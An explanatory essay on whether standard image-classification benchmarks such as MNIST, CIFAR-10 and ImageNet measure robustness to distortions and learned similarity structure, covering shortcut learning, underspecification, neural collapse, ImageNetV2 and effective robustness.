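# Whether standard classification benchmarks measure robustness to distortions and learned similarity structure

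## Standard classification benchmarks and the two properties in question

Image classification is the task of assigning an image to one category from a fixed list, such as labelling a handwritten digit as a 7 or a photograph as a frog. Researchers compare models, now nearly always neural networks, on shared collections of labelled images. They fit each model to one part of the collection (the training set) and measure its accuracy, which is the share of images it labels correctly in the part they held back (the test set). In a standard benchmark, the test images come from the same source as the training images and go through the same processing. The usual examples are MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

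Accuracy often serves as evidence for the larger claim that a model recognises objects. A person who recognises frogs can also identify one in a blurred photograph or through falling snow, and knows that a frog is more like a toad than like a lorry. The first ability is robustness. The second depends on similarity structure, meaning which inputs lie close together for the model and which lie far apart. A benchmark score measures neither directly, and two models can agree on every test image while differing in both. The score may still be informative about them if models that do well on the test set also tend to be robust and to group things sensibly, which only experiments can establish.

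### From labelled images to one number

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write accuracy as P(f(x) = y), the probability that a classifier f returns the correct label y for an image x, where the pairs (x, y) come from a distribution D. D is whatever process produced the images, with its particular writers or search engines and its rules for cropping. The training images are deliberately drawn from D too, so that the test can separate a model that has learned something general about D from one that has only memorised its training examples.

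The history of MNIST shows how much work it can take to match training and test sets. Around 1990 the US Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten census forms, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected handwriting to assess candidate systems. According to *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), the training set in the first release contained handwriting from 2,000 Census Bureau employees, and the test set contained handwriting from 500 high-school students. The students' digits were much harder to read. NIST had intended them as a challenging test from a new population, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), and an evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations confirmed that they were difficult.

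Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges wanted training and test data with similar distributions, so they mixed students' and employees' handwriting in both sets. Each set contained digits from 250 student writers and enough employees' digits to bring the total to 60,000. They shrank every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a greyscale image of 28 by 28, then cut the test set to 10,000 digits. The labels, 0 to 9, came with the NIST collection.

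Training and test sets made in this way also share accidental flaws. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed MNIST's processing step by step and found that a rounding error had left the average digit half a pixel off centre. A model trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the official test set.

The test set is only a sample from D, so the measured accuracy has sampling error. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 images means 100 mistakes, give or take 20. Comparisons between two models on the same images are much more precise, because only the images that exactly one of them gets wrong matter. If one model misses four digits that another gets right, and the reverse never happens, the difference is significant at the 95% level. Yadav and Bottou also rebuilt the 50,000 test digits that LeCun and his colleagues had dropped, and tried well-known classifiers on them. A small network's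 error rate was 0.82% on the official test set and 1.08% on the rebuilt digits. Error rates were slightly off, but the ranking of classifiers held up after twenty-five years of use. Accuracy therefore has a good record here as a measure of performance on more data from the same source.

CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky built with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, cat, frog, truck and so on), with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. They took the images from a web collection of 80 million tiny pictures, each provisionally labelled with the search term used to find it. Paid students then removed the pictures that did not fit. They were told to reject line drawings and pictures with more than one prominent instance of the object, but to keep partly hidden objects and odd viewpoints as long as the object's identity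 was clear. The remaining images were split at random into training and test sets. Neither set therefore contains line drawings, and CIFAR-10 accuracy gives no direct information about how well a model classifies them. Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton made the dataset to evaluate generative models, and it became a classification benchmark later, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2021) page notes.

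ImageNet is far larger, and its name refers to both a database and a benchmark drawn from it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a database of 14,197,122 images filed under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The benchmark uses 1,000 of these concepts, chosen so that none is an ancestor of another, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, so the benchmark includes many fine distinctions between similar breeds. Because the organisers keep the test labels secret, "ImageNet accuracy" usually means accuracy on the validation images.

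The labels again began as search terms, which were the WordNet synonyms for each class. The organisers entered these into several search engines, in English and in languages such as Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then read a definition of the class and picked out the images that contained it. The organisers kept an image if a convincing majority had picked it, and randomly split the newly collected images into validation and test sets. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

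In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to choose among several plausible labels for each of 10,000 validation images. The original workers had only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, without knowing what the other classes were. More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. For 650 of these, most annotators named something other than the official label as the main object. This is compatible with the organisers' low error count, because a label can be true of an image without being the one most people would choose.

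On those 650 images, the models predict the official label much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. For example, photographs in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform. Models probably use the fact that uniforms appear often in the helmet class but helmets seldom appear in the uniform class. Some of a model's accuracy can come from regularities like this, which result from how the dataset was collected and may not hold elsewhere.

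ImageNet has two scores because some pictures contain several objects. The challenge used top-5 error, which counts a prediction as correct if any of the model's five labels matches. Top-1 accuracy allows only one label, and is the stricter and now more common measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich report error rates that correspond to top-1 accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 76.1% for ResNet-50, a later design.

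### From pixels to a label

A model receives a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of its pixels. A neural network passes these through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now called AlexNet, which has 60 million adjustable parameters. It won that year's ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most of its layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

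The last layer before the output produces a list of numbers, or vector, called the image's representation, which stands for the whole image. The final layer holds one set of weights per label. It multiplies the representation by each set and adds up the products to get a score for that label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The label with the highest probability is the model's answer.

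A toy model represents each photograph as two numbers, and its final layer uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". Three photographs have the representations A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3). The model labels A "dog" with a probability of 0.73, B "dog" with a probability of 0.88, and C "cat" with a probability of 0.73.

One common measure of similarity between the three representations is straight-line (Euclidean) distance. From A to B it is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and from A to C it is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so A is closer to the cat than to the other dog. The other common measure, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. To calculate it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at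 right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For A and B it is (3×6 + 4×8) / (5×10) = 1, and for A and C it is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, so by this measure A is closer to the other dog. Because the two measures can rank the same representations in opposite order, any claim about what a model treats as similar is incomplete without the measure used.

### Similarity structure

Similarity structure is the whole pattern of distances between a model's representations of different inputs. Researchers have looked at it since the start of the deep-learning period. The journal version of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* includes a figure that shows five test images, each beside the training images whose representations in the last hidden layer are closest to its own by Euclidean distance. The figure gives an impression of the structure, but five examples are not enough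 to measure it.

Accuracy captures very little of a model's learned similarity structure. It depends on which label ranks highest, and many different arrangements of the representations would produce the same top labels. It also counts all mistakes equally, whether a model confuses one terrier with another or a terrier with a container ship. The ImageNet organisers tried a score called hierarchical error that did distinguish between such mistakes. It weighted each mistake by the height, in the tree of the lexical database WordNet, of the lowest category containing both the right label and the wrong one. Russakovsky and colleagues report that this score ranked the competing entries in the same order as top-1 and top-5 error, and from 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone. This supports using plain accuracy, at least for ranking those entries. However, hierarchical error assessed only output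 labels, and its measure of closeness came from WordNet.

The representation itself matters in practice because people reuse it for other tasks. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, remarks that people who use ImageNet models often have a problem whose labels differ from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They can keep the trained layers and fit a new final layer on top, so they inherit the arrangement of the representations and no longer need the old labels.

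### Robustness, distortions and adversarial perturbations

A robust model keeps giving the right label when the input is distorted or unusual. A distortion changes the image but not its correct label. Hendrycks and Dietterich list ordinary causes for most kinds: poor light produces random noise, a moving camera produces motion blur, ice crystals on a lens produce frost, and file compression leaves artefacts. They extend the definition of accuracy to robustness by averaging P(f(c(x)) = y), the probability that model f labels the distorted image c(x) correctly, over a set of distortions c.

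*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) uses a second definition, in which a network is robust to a distortion when its performance on distorted images is close to its performance on clean ones. If one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% under blur and another's falls from 40% to 38%, the first is more robust by Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition, but the second is more robust by this one, even though it is less accurate on both clean and blurred images.

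The toy model shows how a distortion can make a model mislabel an image. If blur shifts the representation of photograph A from (3, 4) to (4, 3), a distance of only 1.41, the label changes from "dog" to "cat". A shift from (3, 4) to (6, 8) is more than three times as long but leaves the label unchanged. The label therefore depends more on the direction of the shift than on its length.

The concern here is robustness to everyday distortions and unusual inputs, although "robustness" in machine-learning papers often refers only to adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a particular classifier fail. Adversarial robustness is measured by the worst case among changes up to a fixed size, while robustness to noise or fog, which do not depend on the classifier, is measured by average performance. Success on one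 does not guarantee success on the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. The two are still somewhat related, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence made predictions considerably more stable under everyday changes, even though attackers had already bypassed it.

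Unusual inputs, also called "out-of-distribution", are images unlike the training data. Unlike distorted images, they need not have a clean original. Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. The students' digits were out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on the writing of Census Bureau employees, but they became ordinary test images once LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the writers. The mixing made the benchmark better controlled, but the original split had exposed the difficulty of reading handwriting from a new group of people, and a machine for reading census forms has to cope with whoever fills them in.

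## Why equal accuracy can hide different learners

Accuracy measures only whether a model's top label is correct, and only on images like those in the test set, so models that work in quite different ways can get the same score, even a perfect one.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of cat and car photographs. Every cat has a cat's outline and visible fur, and every car has a car's outline and smooth paint. A shape classifier uses the outline. A texture classifier answers "cat" if it detects fur and "car" if it does not. Both score 100% on the test set.

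If the photographs are blurred enough to remove fine texture but leave the outlines readable, the shape classifier still labels every one correctly. The texture classifier detects no fur, so it labels every image "car" and is right half the time, no better than guessing. Testing on a million more sharp photographs from the same source would not have revealed this difference, because both classifiers would have labelled them all correctly. The example is invented, but many real networks rely heavily on texture.

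Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on ordinary test images but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separate these pictures perfectly. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the objects appeared in other positions, so it had learned location. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule, though most people would expect the network to learn it.

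The same paper sorts decision rules into nested groups. Only some rules fit the training images, only some of those also work on test images from the same source, and fewer still keep working when the images change systematically. A standard benchmark can detect memorising, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both work on its test images.

Shortcuts outside the laboratory can be hard to foresee. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. They also argue that collecting more data will not remove the problem. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so a larger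 collection of cow photographs will still mostly show grass.

### Fifty copies of one network

The shape and texture classifiers differ by design. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary training produces such differences by accident. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data.

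They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned a larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), which Google had already trained on about 300 million images, on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting weights for the new layer. They tested every model on ImageNet images distorted at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

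| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy two standard deviations below the mean would label about 15% of pixelated images correctly, and a copy two standard deviations above it about 24%, although their ImageNet scores would be almost identical. On average, any two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet validation images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

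Among copies of the same network, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on distorted images poorly, and every correlation had a 95% confidence interval that included zero. This was almost inevitable, because the copies' ImageNet scores varied no more than random errors would explain, so their real accuracies hardly differed. The result does not apply to models whose accuracies are far apart. BiT's ImageNet accuracy was ten points higher than ResNet-50's, and BiT did better on all the other tests.

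D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the benchmark rewards the wrong rule. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks carried information about the diagnosis, a model that used them would score higher than an equally good model that ignored them, and training would push every copy toward using them. By contrast, training for ImageNet accuracy does not favor the ResNet-50 copies that cope with pixelated images, so the copies vary in this ability, and a user who selects a model by its accuracy gets one that copes only by chance.

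### The same labels with different neighbours

The second invented example concerns similarity structure. A model represents each photograph as a point in a plane. Cat photographs cluster tightly around (0, 0), dogs around (0, 1), cars around (5, 0) and trucks around (5, 1). The model gives each photograph the label of the nearest cluster centre, so accuracy is 100% as long as every photograph lies within 0.5 of its own centre.

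A swapped model exchanges the positions of the dogs and the trucks. It also scores 100%, since every photograph is still closest to its own centre. However, the two models differ on which of a cat, a dog and a truck is the odd one out, a question psychologists also ask people. The odd one out is the item left after setting aside the closest pair. In the original model, the cat and dog are 1 apart and the truck is at least 5 from both, so the truck is the odd one out. In the swapped model, the cat and truck are 1 apart, so the dog is the odd one out.

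Two models can disagree about similarity even if they give every label the same probability on every possible image. The nearest-centre rule is equivalent to a final layer that computes a score for each label. The squared distance from a representation *h* to a centre *m* is |*h*|² − 2*m*·*h* + |*m*|², and |*h*|² is the same for all labels, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of 2*m*·*h* − |*m*|². For "car" this score is 10 times the first coordinate, minus 25. A squeezed model divides every first coordinate by 10 and multiplies the matching weights in the final layer by 10. The scores stay the same for every image, distorted or not, but the car and truck centres move to (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). Among cat, dog and truck, the dog and truck are now the closest pair, so the cat is the odd one out.

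| Distance between centres | Original | Swapped | Squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to dog | 1 | 5.10 | 1 |
| Cat to truck | 5.10 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Dog to truck | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Odd one out | Truck | Dog | Cat |

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that if two models give exactly the same probabilities, and their representations are varied enough to span the whole space, those representations can differ only by an invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation can squeeze, stretch, rotate or slant the space, but cannot fold it. No linear transformation turns the original model into the swapped one, so their probabilities must differ somewhere.

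Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily close while their representations remain dissimilar. Their construction is much like the swap: they rearrange the clusters along with their label weights, then make all the weights longer. Longer weights push the probability of the winning label towards 1, so the models' disagreement about which wrong label comes second makes almost no difference to the probabilities. As the weights grew from length 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The representations did not change, and a measure of how well one set matches a linear transformation of the other stayed at 0.001 or below, where 1 would be a perfect match.

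Retraining a network on CIFAR-10 had a similar effect. The truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run and between the automobiles and the horses in another, though the test losses were nearly equal (1.19 and 1.18). These networks represented each image with only two numbers, far fewer than usual, so the clusters lay in a plane, which leaves little room for arranging them.

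Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured the effect in ten copies of a normal-sized CIFAR-10 network, each trained from different random starting weights. All ten had an accuracy between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each copy, they calculated the distance between every pair of 1,000 test images. In the last layer, one copy's distances accounted for only 44% of the variance in another's. The copies also grew less alike during training, as their accuracy rose.

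The same experiment shows that the swap is an extreme case. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the centres of the ten classes, the shared variance was 88%. The copies largely placed the same classes near each other, and differed mainly in how they arranged individual images within a class. These figures also depend on the distance measure, which was one minus the correlation between two representations. With Euclidean distance, they rise to 74% for images and 95% for class centres.

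### Neural collapse

Longer training can change the similarity structure in ways that accuracy does not measure. Networks usually learn by reducing cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss stays above zero even when a network labels every training image correctly, because the probabilities are still below 1, and researchers often continue training to reduce it further.

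Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined what happens to the representations in this late phase. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same number of training images in every class. Four things happened together, which they named neural collapse:

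- The representations of training images in the same class drew together around the class average.
- The class averages moved towards equal distances from their common centre and equal angles between every pair.
- The final layer's weights for each label lined up with that label's class average.
- The model's decisions came to match the nearest-average rule.

The equal angles between class averages, measured from the common centre, are as wide as they can be. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C − 1). For four classes the limit is −1/3, and the averages form a regular tetrahedron. For 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so every pair is almost at right angles.

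Full collapse would leave no graded similarity between classes. A cat would be exactly as far from a dog as from a truck, so the odd-one-out question would have no answer. Cross-entropy loss does not require graded similarity, because it penalises a low probability for the correct label regardless of which wrong labels received the rest. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) proves that equal spacing is the best solution for balanced classes in a simplified model, which keeps the top layer and treats the representations as quantities to optimise directly. The images play no part in this calculation, so any resemblance between cats and dogs cannot affect the result.

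Papyan and colleagues present collapse as beneficial. From the point where training error reached zero to the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, although it fell for two of the three ImageNet networks. The median change across all 21 was a gain of about 0.35 percentage points. The networks also became more robust to adversarial perturbations. Accuracy can therefore improve while similarity structure disappears.

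Later work has narrowed the conditions under which collapse occurs. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) notes that classes can be equally spaced only if they outnumber the dimensions by at most one, and that other geometric figures appear beyond this limit. The four clusters in the invented example therefore could not be equally spaced in a plane. The layer-peeled analysis also predicts that when some classes have far fewer images than others, a different pattern appears that limits performance on the rare classes.

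Collapse also depends on the training method. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers, the rules for adjusting the weights, across about 3,900 training runs on small image datasets. Collapse appeared with two common optimisers, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, but not with AdamW. Adam and AdamW differ in how they apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam adds the shrinkage to the gradient, while AdamW applies it to the weights separately. Two runs with different settings reached almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse. Perfect training accuracy does not guarantee collapse either. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that a small MNIST network labelled all its training images correctly from the tenth pass through the data onwards, yet did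 not collapse under cross-entropy loss alone.

Collapse is also incomplete. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the collapse seen on training images does not carry over to test images. Even among training images, small differences remain. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five by pairing them, for example airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five new labels. The representations collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. By grouping the representations within each cluster and fitting a new classifier to the recovered groups, they reached 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about as high as training with all ten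 labels. A collapsed network may therefore retain much of its similarity structure in differences too small to affect its labels.

Collapse varies widely in degree, and the most accurate models are not always at the more useful end of the range. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared several training losses that give higher ImageNet accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy. The losses separated the classes to very different degrees. Greater separation went with higher ImageNet accuracy, but the representations worked less well when reused unchanged for other tasks.

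### Why accuracy may still be informative

The argument from underdetermination is about which models could exist, but training produces only some of them. A network's design excludes some rules. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut in the star-and-moon pictures, because it applies the same filters everywhere. The data exclude other rules, since a shortcut that works in a narrow dataset may fail often enough in a varied one to lower the test score. If the remaining solutions tend to be good or bad in several respects at once, accuracy could predict robustness and similarity structure without measuring either.

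Several of the results above are consistent with this. Mehrer and colleagues' networks agreed closely on the arrangement of the classes, although their accuracy did not require it. In Nielsen and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 networks, trucks changed one neighbour but were always next to automobiles. On an artificial task with two-dimensional data, the same researchers found that wider networks learned more similar representations. Larger models may therefore have less freedom in practice than the theorems allow.

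*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) offers some theoretical support too. It proves that, for classifiers and several other kinds of model, representations are nearly fixed up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation, which leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged. Its experiments suggest that this also holds in existing pre-trained models. How nearly the representations are fixed depends on a condition on the mapping from representations to outputs. Without some such condition, the squeezed model would be a counterexample. The result also assumes that the models' output probabilities match, which is a much stronger requirement than equal accuracy. Two ResNet-50 copies that label 16% of the ImageNet images differently do not meet it.

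Accuracy may predict robustness to distortions better than it predicts learned similarity structure, or the reverse, so each relationship has to be measured separately. This requires models with a wide range of accuracies, and retraining one network many times produces copies whose accuracies are too close together. Across models with a wide enough range, accuracy on ordinary test images and accuracy on newly collected photographs tend to rise together.

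## Whether accuracy predicts performance on new and unusual photographs

The mildest test of a model on new images uses a second test set made by the same procedure as the first. When Yadav and Bottou did this for MNIST, a small network's error rate rose by about a quarter of a percentage point. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and found that accuracy fell much more, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The models still ranked in almost the same order as before.

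### ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues collected candidate images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had also searched. They used only photographs uploaded in a similar period, because objects such as mobile phones have changed since. As with the original images, Mechanical Turk workers looked at grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how obviously the image fits its label. Each grid also contained a few original validation images, so the same workers produced selection frequencies for ImageNet. For every class, the researchers then chose ten new photographs with selection frequencies distributed like those of the originals, and removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

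AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on the original images to 44.0% on the new ones. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. PNASNet, the most accurate model on the original images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and ranked third on the new ones. Sampling error for a set of this size is at most about one point either way. Across the whole group, a straight line fits well, with accuracy on the new images equal to about 1.11 times accuracy on the originals, minus 20.2 points.

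By then, researchers had spent most of a decade choosing designs by their scores on the same validation images, so the models might have overfitted those images. If so, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the original ones, because they came after the most rounds of selection. The slope of 1.11 is evidence against this, since models gained slightly more than a point on the new images for each point gained on the original ones. However, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount would not change the slope.

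They concluded that the new images were probably harder, and made two more test sets from the same candidates to see how much the selection rule mattered.

| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread as the original images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

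All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet average accuracy is about 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest. That gap is about as large as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the convolutional networks in the study.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching step itself made ImageNetV2 too hard. With only about ten judgements per image, selection frequency is a noisy estimate. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of two-headed ones. If each fair coin is flipped ten times, a few will land heads every time and look like two-headed coins, but they will land tails about half the time afterwards. Most Flickr candidates were poorer examples of their class than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a filter, so a candidate's high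 measured frequency was often due to chance.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of this effect with a simplified calculation. It assumes that the candidates' true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, whose shape between 0 and 1 is set by two parameters, α and β. After matching on *n* judgements per image, a fraction *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the new set has the intended distribution, and the rest is distributed like the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten judgements per image, these shares are 10/14 (71%) and 4/14 (29%).

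They then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas the first study had measured 71% and 73%. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the originals on the new measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two statistical corrections for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The size of the remaining drop depends on the method, but at least half of the original drop came from how the researchers had selected the images. The reweighting raised every classifier's estimated accuracy, so the dispute is mainly about the size of the drop and casts little doubt on the classifiers' ranking.

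### Why a harder test set can preserve the ranking

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a straight line could arise, but don't claim it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill *s*. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

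The probit transformation, which applies the inverse of Φ to an accuracy, gives (*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1). This increases linearly with skill, *s*. Transformed accuracy on a second test set with a different μ and σ is also linear in *s*, so plotting one transformed accuracy against the other gives a straight line.

Suppose σ is 1 in both sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy falls from 76% to 64% for a classifier with skill 1, and from 92% to 86% for one with skill 2. The better classifier loses about half as many percentage points, although both fall by the same amount, 0.35, on the probit scale. More accurate models can therefore have smaller drops on ImageNetV2 without any special ability to handle new images.

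### Four harder test sets

ImageNetV2 matches the original ImageNet images as closely as possible, while four other well-known sets differ from them on purpose. One of these, ObjectNet, varies the viewpoint, the rotation of the object and the background. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that ImageNet mostly shows objects from the front, since few people would photograph a television from the floor behind it. The same paper reports that when classifiers were tested on computer-generated views of objects from 12 random angles, they named an object correctly from at least one angle far more often than from any single random angle. Part of that gap exists because twelve attempts offer more chances than one, but the result is consistent with the idea that recognition depends on a familiar view.

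According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet's objects also vary more than ImageNet's in scale, contrast and occlusion. Barbu and colleagues, who created ObjectNet, reported that leading models did about 40–45% worse on it than on ImageNet. Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that many of its photographs show cluttered scenes with several objects, so a classifier has to find the right object as well as recognise it. Clutter may therefore account for some of the drop in accuracy that people attribute to viewpoint.

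ImageNet-R tests models on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch tests them on sketches. ImageNet largely excludes such images because its workers were instructed to avoid drawings and paintings.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded many labelled images from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The sizes of the last three sets in the table come from *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025).

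| Test set | Images | Classes | Main difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet | Viewpoint, rotation and background |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Sketches |

Choosing test images because one model misclassified them makes comparisons unfair. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 100 photographs, and each mislabels 30, including 15 that both mislabel. They are equally accurate, but if the first classifier's 30 failures become the test set, the first scores 0% and the second 50%. Using the second classifier's failures instead would reverse the scores.

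Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found a clear effect of this filter on ImageNet-A scores. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The set looked almost impossible at first, and later progress looked unusually fast, partly because the images were selected using a model from a particular year. Taori and colleagues compare this to Swag, a language test of common sense whose questions were filtered in a similar way. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59%, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

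### Effective robustness

One model can be more accurate than another on changed images and still lose more points, as in the earlier example of two models under blur. The same can happen with shifted images, which come from a different source or are of a different kind. Taori and colleagues therefore argue that a measure of robustness should take ordinary accuracy into account. Comparing drops in accuracy is not enough, because the drops also tend to change with ordinary accuracy, as the skill-and-difficulty model shows.

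Their solution is to compare a model with what is normal for its accuracy. They plot ordinary models by their accuracy on both test sets and fit a line, β, that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ordinary images and acc₂ its accuracy on shifted ones. If the line is 1.1 × accuracy − 20, a model with 80% on ordinary images should score 68% on the shifted ones. If it actually scores 73%, its effective robustness is 5 points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

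Researchers fit the line on a transformed scale because a straight line in plain percentages can predict impossible values. For example, the ImageNetV2 line predicts an accuracy of about −3.6% for a model that scores 15% on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues use the logit transformation, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for an accuracy *p*, and then convert the prediction back to an accuracy. The probit transformation has much the same effect.

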